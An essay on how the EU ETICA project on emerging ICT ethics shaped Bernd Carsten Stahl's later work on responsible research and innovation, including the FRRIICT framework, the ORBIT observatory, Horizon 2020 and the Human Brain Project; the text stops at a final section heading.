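# ETICA's influence on Bernd Carsten Stahl's work in responsible innovation and AI ethics

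## What ETICA did and what it recommended

ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) was a European research project on the ethics of information and communication technology (ICT). It ran from April 2009 to May 2011 with funding from the European Commission's Seventh Framework Programme and had twelve partners from seven EU countries. The partners wanted to know which computing technologies would matter in 10 to 15 years and which ethical problems these would probably bring, so that policy makers and researchers could act before the problems arose. They chose eleven technologies, including artificial intelligence.

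Bernd Carsten Stahl coordinated ETICA from the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester, which he directed from 2010 to 2022. He is now Professor of Critical Research in Technology at the University of Nottingham. Much of his work since ETICA concerns responsible research and innovation (RRI), the effort to align the process and results of research with society's values, needs and expectations. RRI implies intervening in research, and Stahl (2016) treated the justification of such interventions as an open question in *Ethics of European institutions as normative foundation of responsible research and innovation*.

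ETICA started from the complaint that societies usually wait until a technology causes a scandal, then look for someone to blame and try to fit a remedy to systems already in place. Acting earlier is also difficult, as David Collingridge had explained in *The Social Control of Technology*. Nobody knows a technology's effects while it is young and easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change.

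### Choosing the technologies

The consortium first defined emerging technologies as those likely to become socially and economically relevant within 10 to 15 years. ICT research takes roughly that long to reach wide use, so the technologies that would matter by then were already in laboratories, and studying current research could give a reasonable idea of them.

ETICA also described technologies at a high level. It defined a technology as a socio-technical system that carries a view of human beings and can change how they interact with the world. The consortium's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, explains this choice. The number of possible devices, applications and settings is practically infinite, so nobody can examine them all. Single devices also seldom change people's capabilities, freedoms or choices enough to affect their lives in an ethically relevant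 way. The definition also let the team ignore passing fashions unless something larger lay behind them.

To find technologies that fitted, the team read 27 documents. Some came from governments and funding bodies, which can make a vision real by funding it, and others from research institutions, which know what goes on in the laboratories. The team recorded its findings in a common grid that separated technologies (such as the future internet) from applications (service robots for the elderly) and artefacts (wireless sensor networks). The grid also recorded social impacts, critical issues, capabilities and constraints. The team stopped when further documents added nothing new. By then, according to Stahl's *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*, it had more than 100 technologies, 70 application examples and 40 artefacts. Many of these overlapped, and after several rounds of merging and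 outside comment, eleven high-level technologies remained.

Stahl and Flick conceded in *ETICA Workshop on Computer Ethics* that a method relying on government and research institution publications can have blind spots. The consortium therefore checked its list with focus groups of technology users, a survey of development project leaders, and a comparison with other futures research.

Even so, ETICA claimed only that its account of the future was plausible. Stahl and his co-author Catherine Flick placed the project in the field of foresight, whose practitioners describe several possible futures so that people can choose among them and act in time. The consortium acknowledged that it might have picked the wrong technologies, that the ethical issues might never arise and that its recommendations might not work. It defended the exercise on democratic grounds, arguing that a society that has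 to decide how to regulate technology needs some shared picture of what is coming, and that a fallible picture is better than waiting. These caveats make the project hard to refute as a whole, but its list and ranking are definite enough to compare with events.

### Finding and rating the ethical issues

A group at Delft University of Technology looked for the ethical issues raised by each technology. It accepted as an ethical issue whatever the literature on computer and information ethics presented as one, rather than starting from a single theory such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The group ran publications from 2003 onwards through a bibliometric tool, which maps the terms that occur close together, and used the map as the starting point for a closer reading. It worked from each technology's defining features and turned to the application examples when the features were not enough.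 Where it found nothing in computer ethics, it looked in neighbouring fields.

The familiar topics of privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security came up repeatedly. Stahl also listed many issues that no regulation yet covered, including whether a machine can persuade or coerce its users, who is liable for what an autonomous system does, whether there is such a thing as machine ethics, and how these technologies affect our view of human beings.

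Scholars had already discussed AI in depth, along with robotics and human-machine symbiosis, so ETICA's work on AI collected an existing debate. The Delft group found almost nothing on quantum computing and bioelectronics. A weakness of the method was that the length of the list for each technology depended on how many people had written about it, so a short list did not mean that the technology was harmless.

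The analysis of robotics, the technology on the list closest to AI, illustrates the issues the Delft group collected. Mobile robots can gather data in places where computers could not. Autonomous robots raise questions about who is responsible when they do harm, whether their makers can or should build ethical behaviour into them, and at what stage robots might deserve rights. Stahl and Flick also reported a concern about competition between robots and people, which was already visible where robots had taken over human work. Other issues were highly speculative, involving technology beyond the immediate reach of research.

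In August 2010 the consortium tried out its technology descriptions at a summer school in Helsingborg, Sweden. The participants discussed eight of the eleven technologies (AI was not among them) and named many of the issues that ETICA had found. Stahl and Flick concluded that the analyses were compatible with what educated lay people would see. This is weak evidence, since the school's theme was privacy and the consortium had sought out participants whose expertise was close to its own. It is more instructive that the participants went straight to applications, such as military or healthcare robots, while ETICA's analysis stayed with general features. On neuroelectronics, which connects electronic devices to the nervous system, they worried about torture and deliberate changes of personality, neither of which ETICA's analysis had covered specifically. Defining a technology at a high level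 keeps the analysis manageable, but the analysis can then miss the uses that people fear most.

The partners then rated the technologies, led by the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe. According to ITAS's *ETICA* page, they judged them from the viewpoints of technology assessment, ethics, gender and law. Each viewpoint produced a different assessment of AI.

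The technology assessors tried to separate hype from likely reality, and used AI as their cautionary example. AI had gone through two "winters", periods when interest and funding dried up because the field had failed to meet exaggerated expectations. The assessors warned that too much hype can distract from the promising core of a technology.

For the ethical evaluation, Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg reconstructed what they called the ethics of European institutions from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the opinions of European and national ethics committees and other official documents. They then assessed how likely each technology was to conflict with values such as human dignity, privacy and justice. They rated the likelihood "very high" for robotics, neuroelectronics, human-machine symbiosis and ambient intelligence (computing that disappears into people's surroundings and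 responds to them), because these technologies affected or might affect human dignity. They rated it "high" for AI. The difference between the ratings for AI and robotics is not easy to defend, since much of what is troubling about autonomous robots comes from their software.

The gender team at the University of Łódź reviewed more than 100 publications and counted AI among the technologies that could improve equality in the labour market. It found very little about robotics in that literature. The lawyers, from the Eötvös Károly Policy Institute in Budapest, reviewed 182 documents from the corpus of EU law and found that legislators had hardly noticed emerging technologies.

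An expert workshop then helped to combine the four assessments into one ranking of the technologies by how likely they were to come into existence and to raise ethical debate. Closely related technologies shared a place. A dash in the table means that the consortium's final report on CORDIS gives neither of Capurro and Nagenborg's two ratings for that technology.

| Technology | Likelihood of ethical issues (ethics of European institutions) | Place in the final ranking |
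|---|---|---|
| Ambient intelligence | very high | 1 |
| Virtual and augmented reality | high | 2 |
| Future internet | – | 3 |
| Artificial intelligence | high | 4 |
| Robotics | very high | 4 |
| Affective computing | high | 4 |
| Neuroelectronics | very high | 5 |
| Human-machine symbiosis | very high | 5 |
| Bioelectronics | high | 5 |
| Cloud computing | – | 6 |
| Quantum computing | – | 7 |

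The 10 to 15 years are now almost over, and the consortium's doubts about cloud computing now look the most mistaken. It suspected that the term repackaged older ideas, such as moving software from the desktop to a central system, and wondered whether the cloud would remain restricted to certain applications or users. Companies and public bodies now routinely use it to rent storage and computing power. The ethical analysis of cloud computing was much more accurate. Stahl and Flick named loss of control over data, monopolies and user lock-in, and in 2023 the EU adopted a Data Act meant partly to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. The consortium was right to include AI but ranked it too low. Caution about hype was reasonable after two AI winters, but neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, a year after the project ended, and OpenAI released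 ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2024 the EU adopted an AI Act, in a field where ETICA's lawyers had found almost nothing. By 2026 AI overshadows the other ten technologies in public debate, including virtual and augmented reality, which ranked two places above it. The consortium was right that quantum computing would not mature within about ten years.

### The critique of ethics review

ETICA's sharpest criticism was of how ethics review worked in EU research, where it was responsible for acting on forecasts of ethical problems. Applicants for ICT research funding under the Seventh Framework Programme filled in an ethics checklist. Technical experts looked at the checklist while evaluating the proposal, and an ethics panel examined the project only if those experts flagged it.

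Stahl, Rainey and Goujon traced this procedure to biomedical ethics in a working paper also called *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*. The model suits medical trials, where researchers can ask each patient for informed consent and few people doubt that the research is worth doing. Consent protects the individual participant, but it does not help when a technology changes society at large or when the purpose of the research is disputed. To see how much the procedure would miss, Stahl coloured ETICA's issues green, yellow or red, with green for issues that the checklist and panel would probably catch and red for those they would probably miss. He concluded that the procedure could not deal with a significant number of the issues.

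Philippe Goujon and Stephen Rainey at the University of Namur, who did the project's work on governance, asked how experts arrive at ethical norms, the rules that tell people what they ought to do. They argued that people have to understand a rule before they can accept it, and that they understand it from within their own history, culture and beliefs. Committees, however, tend to write rules as if good intentions were enough to make others accept them. Experts see the problems that their training has taught them to see, so if they fix the list of issues in advance, it may not match what people will feel when they live with the technology. A checklist for a service robot for the elderly, for example, will establish whether trial participants gave their consent, but it can easily leave out what receiving care from a machine means to them. Goujon and Rainey also found that committees and focus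 groups meet too late, and mostly serve to authorise decisions that others have already made.

They proposed changing how the existing instruments were used rather than abolishing them. A checklist could serve as a starting point for reflection, and a review that had been a test of legal compliance could become a conversation in which both sides learn. Experts would set the scope of the discussion, but the issues themselves would emerge from people's accounts of their own lives. In this view, any ethical assessment has to ask what the issues are, for whom they are issues, why they arise and on what basis somebody has determined them.

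ETICA had compiled its own list of issues from the writings of experts, which is close to the practice that its governance team faulted. The consortium's best defence is that it never offered the list as final and called its findings a snapshot that would soon be out of date. The philosopher Brey (2021) later compared the strengths and weaknesses of ETICA's approach with those of two other methods that use forecasting.

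### The recommendations

The consortium presented its recommendations at the European Parliament in March 2011. Three of them were for policy makers, and they depended on one another.

ETICA recommended that policy makers create a regulatory framework for ethical impact assessment, a structured study of a technology's likely ethical effects. It would be modelled on existing assessments for the environment, privacy and equality. The framework would give developers a procedure and, most importantly, an incentive, since they otherwise have little reason to spend time on ethical effects. It should also prompt legislators to consider legal solutions to foreseeable problems before a technology is in use.

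Most engineers are not experts in ethics, so the consortium recommended an ICT ethics observatory, a public store of knowledge that its community of users would own. It would hold research on ICT ethics, the results of past projects, the opinions of national ethics committees and examples of successful governance. People carrying out impact assessments could draw on it, and it would give early warning of issues that might require legislation.

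Neither instrument addresses the objection that experts alone decide what counts as an issue. To address it, the consortium proposed a permanent forum where civil society, industry and other stakeholders could exchange views, seek agreement on good practice and reach policy makers. The final report on CORDIS links the forum to a theory of responsibility in which people must settle what a developer should achieve before anyone can hold the developer responsible. The aim of consensus is optimistic, because companies and civil society groups often want different things from a technology. The recommendation does not specify what happens when they fail to agree.

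The consortium made two further recommendations to industry, researchers and civil society organisations. The first was to incorporate ethics into ICT research and development, and to recognise that compliance with the law is not always sufficient. The second was to facilitate ethical reflexivity in their projects, meaning the habit of questioning one's own assumptions about what the ethical issues are. Teams should identify issues and look for solutions at the same time, involve people from outside, and return to their initial list of issues as the work proceeds. The reason given was that ethical issues depend on context and need people with local knowledge, which plainly shows the influence of Goujon and Rainey.

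When ETICA's funding ended in May 2011, the project had not determined what institutional form the impact assessments should take, who would maintain an observatory, or who would pay for it. As a first step, the consortium moved its descriptions of the technologies, their ethical issues and the recommendations into a wiki, which it chose because anyone could access the content.

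## The UK framework for responsible innovation in computing and the ORBIT observatory

The Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (FRRIICT), a British project, began in 2011, the year ETICA ended. Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford led it, with Stahl as co-investigator. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UK's biggest funder of ICT research, paid for it. According to ETICA's archive website, many of ETICA's results went into FRRIICT, and some are included in its main output. The website does not list which ones.

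*Framework for Responsible Research & Innovation in ICT*, a page by project partner Horizon, lists three aims: to understand the ethical dilemmas of ICT researchers, to recommend good practice to them and to EPSRC, and to create a self-sustaining "ICT Observatory" that would give the community access to the project's results. ETICA had also recommended an observatory.

### From computer ethics to responsible innovation

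ETICA had taken its list of issues from the literature on computer ethics. In *From computer ethics to responsible research and innovation in ICT*, Stahl, Eden and colleagues (2014) argued that this field had reached its limits. The word "computer" once referred to a distinct machine, but computing is now part of cars, telephones and most other devices, and is merging with biotechnology and nanotechnology. Scholars in the field mostly clarify concepts and do little empirical research, and critics had long doubted that practitioners could use the results. Some of the field's standard ideas also fit modern computing badly. One is informed consent, as ETICA had already found in its critique of ethics review. Another is that one person is responsible for one clear action, which is hard to apply when many people and systems contribute to an outcome.

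Stahl and colleagues proposed RRI as the broader approach. They called it a "meta-responsibility", meaning a responsibility for coordinating other responsibilities. RRI would align existing ethics review, risk assessment, public engagement and researcher training so that together they led to research that society finds acceptable and desirable. They described the change as an evolution because computer ethics would continue as part of RRI.

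The argument is convincing about the scope of computer ethics but weaker on practical relevance, because in 2014 nobody had much evidence that RRI worked any better. Stahl and his co-authors admitted that its success was uncertain and that researchers might see it as a threat to academic freedom. One clear advantage of RRI was that research funders had adopted it and could ask applicants to take it seriously.

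### The interview study

FRRIICT began by asking computing researchers what they thought they were responsible for. *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Eden, Jirotka and Stahl, 2013) reports 67 interviews, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The team interviewed 48 academic researchers, from doctoral students to professors, and 11 people from funding bodies. The others came from companies, professional organisations and civil society. An article by Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues for BCS, the British professional body for computing, gives the number of ICT researchers as 45. The team chose to cover many areas of computing rather than study a few in depth.

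Many interviewees understood responsibility as following the rules on laboratory safety, data protection and informed consent. Those who did fundamental research often thought that its social consequences were a matter for whoever applied it. One roboticist had helped to build a robot that could throw a ball six metres, up from one metre in earlier versions, and felt that how this ability was used was not the team's concern. Yet interviewees also described dilemmas in their own projects, such as the worry some had about helping to create a surveillance society or replacing workers with machines. Many resisted thinking about harmful effects, but by the end of the interview some acknowledged that nobody had ever asked them to.

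The funding system gave researchers little reason to start. Applicants had to describe the benefits of their research but not the risks, and some feared they would lose a grant if they mentioned any. ETICA had similarly argued that developers needed an incentive to carry out impact assessments. The finding about applicants suggests that guidance for individual researchers will have limited effect unless funders change what they reward.

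Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, turned the interviewees' difficulties into four headings, the 4Ps:

- Product covers the difficulty of predicting uses. Fundamental research has no settled use, and companies and users adapt applied research in ways its creators did not foresee.
- Process covers speed. A developer can release software that spreads around the world on the same day, with little or no oversight.
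- People covers the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to establish who should answer for its effects.
- Purpose covers the blurred boundaries between systems. As technologies merge, it becomes harder to tell what any one of them is for.

The interviews were probably not the only origin of these headings. In 2013 Eden and her co-authors had introduced many hands and merging technologies as ideas from existing literature, before presenting their findings. The sorting is also loose. The version of the framework that researchers now use puts the open-ended nature of computing under purpose and its pervasiveness under product, roughly the reverse of their placement in the 2017 article. This does little harm in practice, because a project team is supposed to work through all four headings, but it suggests that the 4Ps are useful prompts more than a theory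 of what makes computing different.

### The AREA and 4P grid

The team combined the 4Ps with AREA, a scheme that EPSRC had already adopted for all the fields it funds. AREA came from the work of Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten on responsible innovation, a field whose early debates concerned nanotechnology and geoengineering. ORBIT's *RRI Foundation Course*, a handbook for researchers, explains AREA's four steps. Researchers anticipate by exploring possible effects, intended or not, without trying to predict them. They reflect by questioning the motives, assumptions and uncertainties behind the research. They then engage other people in this discussion, and act by letting the results influence the direction of the work.

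The two schemes form a grid of sixteen cells. The table gives a shortened sample of the questions in ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT*.

| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Is the planned method acceptable? | Will the product be socially desirable and sustainable? | Why do this research? | Are the right stakeholders included? |
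| Reflect | How will the team examine its own process? | How might people use or misuse it? | Is the research controversial? | Who benefits, and who is responsible if things go wrong? |
| Engage | How can a wide group take part? | What do they think of the product? | Is the research agenda acceptable? | Who sets the priorities, and for whom? |
| Act | How can the project stay flexible? | What would make the product more desirable? | How can the team make sure the future it implies is desirable? | Who matters, and what training do people need? |

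Most cells also contain suggestions. Those for reflecting on a product include misuse cases, in which a team works out how somebody could abuse the technology. One suggestion under "act" is a departmental ethics committee that can deal with ICT, which is close to what ETICA found missing from ethics review. The "engage" row is the least helpful, since three of its four cells suggest "public engagement mechanisms" without explaining what those are.

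The BCS article illustrates the need for such questions with a software engineer helping to build an emotionally aware robot so that older people can live at home for longer. In *Responsible Research in IT*, Nulli, Stahl and colleagues (2018) discussed a similar device, which judges a person's mood from signals such as heartbeat, posture and tone of voice. The concerns in both articles fit the grid well, although neither article applies it to its robot cell by cell.

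Under process, the engineer would consider whether frail people can safely take part in trials and have given informed consent. Under product, the team would consider who can see the data the robot stores, and what happens if its owner starts to treat it as a person. Family members and professional carers can direct the robot remotely, so the team would also consider the older person's independence. Purpose covers the engineer's wider doubt about living in a society that leaves the care of the elderly to machines. Under people, the team would ask who is in control and who answers for an injury. The team could then let older people and carers try a prototype, and change the design in response, for example by limiting what relatives can do remotely.

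Some of these people will disagree with each other. Roboticists told the FRRIICT interviewers that their community was debating whether patients should be able to turn off assistive robots. An older person may well want an off switch, while worried relatives would rather disable it. Using the grid can reveal this conflict before the robot is finished, but the grid has no rule for resolving it.

Jirotka and colleagues accepted this limit. They wrote that many questions about ICT projects arise from opposing interests, which will not disappear. In their view, the framework can help people understand their own and others' positions and make better-informed decisions. They also acknowledged that democracies usually lack consensus on what is desirable, and that organisations can misuse stakeholder engagement for their own aims. In response, they proposed keeping the framework open to challenge,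 adapting it to each project and spreading responsibility across funders, professional bodies and research teams.

That is a fair defence of a tool for discussion, but the grid gives no one new power over a project. A team can answer every question in it and carry on as planned. The 2013 conference paper described a stronger measure, stage-gating, in which an independent panel reviews a project at set points and advises the funder whether to change its course. The grid includes stage-gating as one optional method among many.

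### ORBIT from 2017 to the present

FRRIICT built a prototype of its observatory, and EPSRC then looked for a contractor to run a permanent service for ICT researchers. The contract notice, UK Shared Business Services' *United Kingdom-Swindon* (2016), gave an estimated cost of £1 million over five years, of which EPSRC would pay £450,000. Subscriptions were expected to cover a significant part of the cost, and the service was expected to be self-sustaining by the end of the five years. De Montfort University submitted the only bid.

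The result was the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (ORBIT), which started in January 2017 under Stahl and Jirotka. De Montfort University's *DMU and Oxford University to lead significant new technology ethics project* reported its public launch at the Palace of Westminster a year later. ORBIT offered workshops, training, online resources and help with funding proposals, and founded an open-access journal. Elsevier has since published the *Journal of Responsible Technology* on ORBIT's behalf. In 2018 EPSRC made RRI training compulsory for PhD students in a call for new centres for doctoral training, which gave ORBIT a steady source of customers.

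The EPSRC grant ended in early 2022, and a not-for-profit company, ORBIT-RRI Ltd, took over. Its members, according to ORBIT, are De Montfort University, the University of Oxford and three directors. Stahl and Jirotka are still listed as co-investigators. The company supports itself more by selling courses than through the subscriptions that EPSRC had envisaged, and it puts any surplus into free materials. ORBIT now has seven courses, on subjects including stakeholder engagement, data governance and the design of ethical AI systems. It also trains companies in the AI literacy that the EU's AI Act requires of them.

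The one-day foundation course centres on case studies and exercises. In one exercise, participants sort cards showing social groups by whether they have a say in research, then discuss their choices. The handbook presents the AREA grid alongside the European Commission's six keys of RRI. ORBIT also offers researchers a free online self-assessment tool. They answer questions about themselves, their organisation and their project in eleven steps, and the tool estimates how closely they follow the principles of RRI.

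De Montfort University, which hosts ORBIT, told the UK's 2021 research assessment that *Responsible research and innovation in the digital age* was the basis for ORBIT's training of about 1,000 PhD students at 22 doctoral centres. On the online course platform Udemy, ORBIT says it has trained more than 6,000 researchers from universities and industry, at 32 institutions. ORBIT does not appear to have published its income. The company-data website Endole, in its entry *Orbit Rri Limited*, gives only broad ranges, with turnover below £1 million and fewer than ten employees.

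There is also no published measure of whether the training changes what researchers do. *Assessing responsible innovation training* (Stahl et al., 2023) addresses how to judge such courses. The closest evidence of an effect comes from *Built in, not bolted on* (Ten Holter, Stahl and Jirotka, 2023), a study of doctoral centres. It found that the centres had adopted responsible innovation very unevenly and that making it part of researchers' thinking would take greater organisational change. All three authors work with ORBIT, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success.

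### ORBIT and the observatory that ETICA recommended

ETICA's final report on CORDIS gave its proposed observatory six functions. ORBIT performs some of them.

| Function in ETICA's recommendation | What ORBIT offers |
|---|---|
| Collect and communicate the concepts, methods and issues of ICT ethics | Free guides, mainly to the methods of RRI |
| Provide a public store of research that its community owns | Free materials, controlled by a company with five members |
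| Give examples of good approaches and governance | Case studies, now about ORBIT's own training programmes |
| Circulate past research and the opinions of national ethics committees | A journal, but no collection of opinions among its listed resources |
| Support ethical impact assessment | A self-assessment tool that measures alignment with RRI |
| Give early warning of issues that may need legislation | No such service among those it lists |

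The early plans were closer to ETICA's. In 2013 Eden and colleagues were filling FRRIICT's online observatory with case studies of ethical dilemmas, such as how to obtain consent online and how to design technology with children. In 2018 Nulli and colleagues still listed cases and descriptions of technologies among ORBIT's resources. Such descriptions were also the core of the wiki that ETICA had called a first step towards an observatory. Stahl's centre at De Montfort hosted the project's new website. Even so, neither ETICA's archive website nor ORBIT's own history connects the wiki with ORBIT.

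Money probably explains much of the change. EPSRC's contract was for advice, guidance and support, and it required the service to eventually pay for itself. Universities that have to train their PhD students will pay for a course, but it is much less clear who would pay ORBIT to warn legislators about a technology still in the laboratory. ORBIT's courses on the AI Act show how far it has moved from that function, since they help companies comply with a law that legislators have already passed.

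The 2013 conference paper and the 2017 article on the 4Ps do not mention ETICA, and ORBIT traces its origins to EPSRC's research programme. Only the 2014 paper on computer ethics names both ETICA and FRRIICT. Its acknowledgements credit FRRIICT's activities and ETICA's grant, so both projects supported the same work. They do not identify ETICA as the source of the framework or the observatory.

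## Responsible innovation in Horizon 2020 and the Human Brain Project

In 2011, while FRRIICT was starting in Britain, the European Commission was planning Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ran from 2014 to 2020. The Commission made RRI a theme for the whole programme. Horizon 2020 also paid for most of the Human Brain Project, in which Stahl and his colleagues spent ten years trying to put RRI into practice.

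### ETICA's contacts with policy makers

The European Parliament's technology assessment panel co-hosted ETICA's final event on 31 March 2011. According to the project's report on CORDIS, the speakers included the European Data Protection Supervisor and the head of the European Science Foundation, and Google and IBM were among the companies that attended. Four weeks later ETICA and another EU project, EGAIS, held two days of training in Brussels for ethics experts and the officials who manage EU research projects.

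Stahl and Philippe Goujon, who led ETICA's governance study, were among the first outside experts to address the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the President of the Commission. The group was preparing an opinion on the ethics of ICT, which it published in February 2012. In May 2011 Stahl took part in the first workshop for a planned Commission recommendation to member states on responsible innovation. That year he also contributed a chapter, *IT for a Better Future*, to a volume on RRI edited by Commission official René von Schomberg. The chapter used ETICA's findings and recommendations to outline a framework for responsible innovation.

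ETICA thus reached officials while they were working out what RRI should mean, although this does not prove that they adopted its ideas. De Montfort University went further in its submission to the REF, the UK's 2014 research assessment, claiming that research from Stahl's centre had contributed directly to the European Group's opinion, which Horizon 2020 then adopted as a set of underpinning principles. It also said that other findings from the centre had informed the programme's RRI theme. The summary of the submission does not name ETICA, and universities have a reason to describe their influence generously because the assessment affects their funding.

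Other universities made similar claims in the same exercise. Durham said its research on public concerns about nanotechnology and geoengineering had made a major contribution to the responsible innovation framework and directly affected European policy debate. Nikolas Rose's group at King's College London said it had devised the first detailed frameworks for applying RRI to synthetic biology and new neurotechnologies.

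All these claims may be partly true, since RRI had many sources, of which ETICA was at most one. Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, list technology assessment, science and technology studies, corporate social responsibility and earlier EU research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of science as sources. The Institute for Advanced Studies' policy brief *The EU Promotes Responsible Research and Innovation in Principle* traces RRI's foundations to the EU's Sixth Framework Programme, which ended in 2006, three years before ETICA began.

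### The six keys

Von Schomberg had defined RRI as a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that innovation becomes ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable. The Commission unit that promoted RRI did not emphasise this process. To win support from colleagues, according to Tabarés and colleagues, it used RRI as an umbrella for six themes that already had policies of their own:

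- Public engagement brings citizens and their organisations into research.
- Open access makes publications and data freely available.
- Gender equality covers the balance of research teams and attention to gender in the research itself.
- Ethics covers research integrity and the protection of people, animals and personal data.
- Science education helps people understand research and take part in it.
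- Governance covers the arrangements that hold the other five together.

The keys are easier to check than the steps of AREA, the UK scheme, but also easier to satisfy without much thought. A project can publish its papers openly and employ equal numbers of men and women without ever discussing whether its aim is a good one. The keys also show little visible influence from ETICA. Ethics and public engagement were central to ETICA's recommendations, but so were an impact assessment and an observatory, and neither became a key.

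### How far Horizon 2020 applied RRI

The most detailed evidence comes from NewHoRRIzon, an EU-funded project coordinated by the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna. Its researchers read policy documents and conducted more than 150 interviews across all 19 of Horizon 2020's programme lines. They published their main result in *Science* in July 2020. According to the institute's summary, RRI appeared in strategy documents, was less prominent in the calls for proposals and was largely absent from the project selection criteria. Applicants therefore had little reason to plan for it.

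Tabarés and colleagues examined eight of the programme lines more closely, using 112 of these interviews with researchers, companies, officials and civil society organisations. The table shows how far each line had adopted RRI.

| Programme line | Budget (€ billion) | Adoption of RRI |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | 13.0 | None, though a few applicants addressed some keys themselves |
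| Industrial technologies | 13.0 | Some keys in projects, but no RRI in programme documents, calls or selection criteria |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (research training and mobility) | 6.1 | Partial, and missing from selection criteria |
| Food and bioeconomy | 3.7 | Present at every level |
| Climate and environment | 3.0 | Partial, and missing from selection criteria |
| Security | 1.7 | Partial, and missing from selection criteria |
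| Euratom (nuclear research) | 1.6 (2014–2018) | None beyond the standard ethics requirements |
| Widening participation | 0.9 | Mentioned in programme documents from 2016, with little effect |

In their conclusion, Tabarés and colleagues list environment with food among the lines that adopted RRI at every level, which contradicts their analysis.

The interviews help to explain the pattern. People connected with the European Research Council saw RRI as a threat to its rule of funding research on scientific excellence alone. Companies worried that openness would help their competitors. The "citizens" that security projects listed among their stakeholders were practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives. Even in the food research programme, one interviewee's colleagues reacted to RRI as if to ask, "Do you mean that we have been irresponsible so far?"

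Low awareness of the term does not prove that researchers behaved irresponsibly. Some food and environment projects routinely involved farmers or citizens, which Tabarés and colleagues call "de facto RRI". Both publications also come from one project, whose task was to promote RRI, so they are not independent evidence. Their main finding is still persuasive, because anyone can check the selection criteria. The Commission's own evaluations in 2017 and 2020 also found that implementation was limited and diffuse.

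Science with and for Society, the funding line devoted to RRI, received only €462 million, about 0.6% of the Horizon 2020 budget. It produced many guides and tools, but researchers in other lines often did not know about them. It also produced further research on responsibility, and Horizon 2020 funded Stahl's SHERPA project on AI.

NewHoRRIzon asked the Commission to make every proposal in the next programme, Horizon Europe (2021–2027), include RRI tasks with a budget, and to have evaluators judge those tasks. Instead, the Commission merged Science with and for Society into the funding line for widening participation. Horizon Europe kept parts of RRI separately, making open access compulsory and giving citizens a role in its "missions", large programmes directed at particular social problems.

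In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034, with a budget of €175 billion and close ties to a new European Competitiveness Fund. Much of the debate was about how far the fund should steer research and whether the programme should support technology with military uses. Tabarés and colleagues found that economic aims left little room for RRI in Horizon 2020, and those aims are at least as prominent in the new plans.

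### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project (HBP) ran from 2013 to 2023 with a budget of about €450 million and more than 100 partner organisations. It first set out to simulate the human brain on computers, and later focused on building digital infrastructure for neuroscience. Its ethics and society programme received roughly 3% of the budget. Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues believed this was the largest investment in responsible research and innovation (RRI) in any single project (*From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design*, 2021). RRI should therefore have had a better chance of changing research in the HBP than elsewhere.

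The programme did not originate with ETICA. The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux chaired its first planning meeting in Paris in 2011, and he and the philosopher Kathinka Evers became its first leaders, as they recall in Bitsch's 2023 anthology *Ethics and Society in Brain Research*. Stahl led the work on ethics management and later became the project's ethics director.

The team organised its work around AREA. A Foresight Lab handled anticipation, philosophers reflection, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation public engagement, and Stahl's group action. Other parts of the HBP were responsible for open data and science education, two of the Commission's keys.

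Rose's group at King's College London ran the Foresight Lab until 2020. Its members interviewed experts, scanned research for new developments and wrote scenarios of possible futures. The lab was the part of the HBP most like ETICA, but its members traced their approach to their own earlier work on synthetic biology. They also worked much more closely with the people doing the research than ETICA had. In workshops on "dual use", which usually means the military use of civilian research, they and the HBP's scientists and engineers wrote scenarios resembling science fiction. One concern was who might exploit an openly accessible supercomputer. The lab concluded that the distinction between civilian and military was too crude, and proposed looking at harmful political, security, intelligence and military uses. The HBP later set up a working group on dual use.

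The public engagement team consulted more than 3,300 citizens across Europe in the project's first seven years. The results contributed to three published Opinions, on data protection, dual use and AI, which made recommendations to the project. However, Stahl and colleagues admitted finding it hard to follow what happened to particular recommendations once they had passed through the HBP's many groups. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of the consultations' influence.

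### Meta-responsibility and the rapporteurs

Stahl's group began as an ethics management service, after the HBP fell short of ethics rules. The group soon decided that orders from above would not work in such a varied project, and turned the service into Ethics Support.

*Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, a chapter by Stephen Rainey, Stahl and colleagues, answers the question of who was responsible for ethics in the HBP with "You are!" Each researcher remained responsible for their own work. Ethics Support took on what Stahl had earlier called a "meta-responsibility", helping others meet their responsibilities and keeping the discussion between them open and well informed. Rainey had worked on ETICA's governance study, although the chapter does not mention ETICA.

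Laboratories that experimented on animals followed a fairly conventional process, in which the laboratory's leader filled in a questionnaire and obtained approval from the local authorities. Ethics Support recorded the approval in a registry and followed up anything missing. Issues without clear rules, such as some raised by robots, needed more discussion. The team placed them on an "ethics map" according to how likely they were to arise and to affect society. It then drafted an action plan and agreed it with the scientists concerned. Members of the public could also submit issues through a website.

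The Ethics Rapporteur Programme connected this system to the laboratories. Each HBP subproject appointed a researcher who knew its work well, looked out for ethical problems and described them in a regularly updated one-page document. The rapporteurs met Ethics Support and an independent Ethics Advisory Board, whose members each worked with particular rapporteurs. This arrangement partly met Goujon and Rainey's objection to lists fixed in advance by experts, but the rapporteurs were scientists, and people outside the project still depended on consultations and the website. Ethics Support also had to keep rebuilding the network as staff changed.

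Meta-responsibility is a sensible description of a coordinator's job, but it is vague about who must act when discussion falls short. According to Rainey and colleagues, everyone who contributed to the discussion shares responsibility for putting it right. In a project with hundreds of researchers, that may mean nobody in particular has to act.

### Dialogue as a supplement to ethics review

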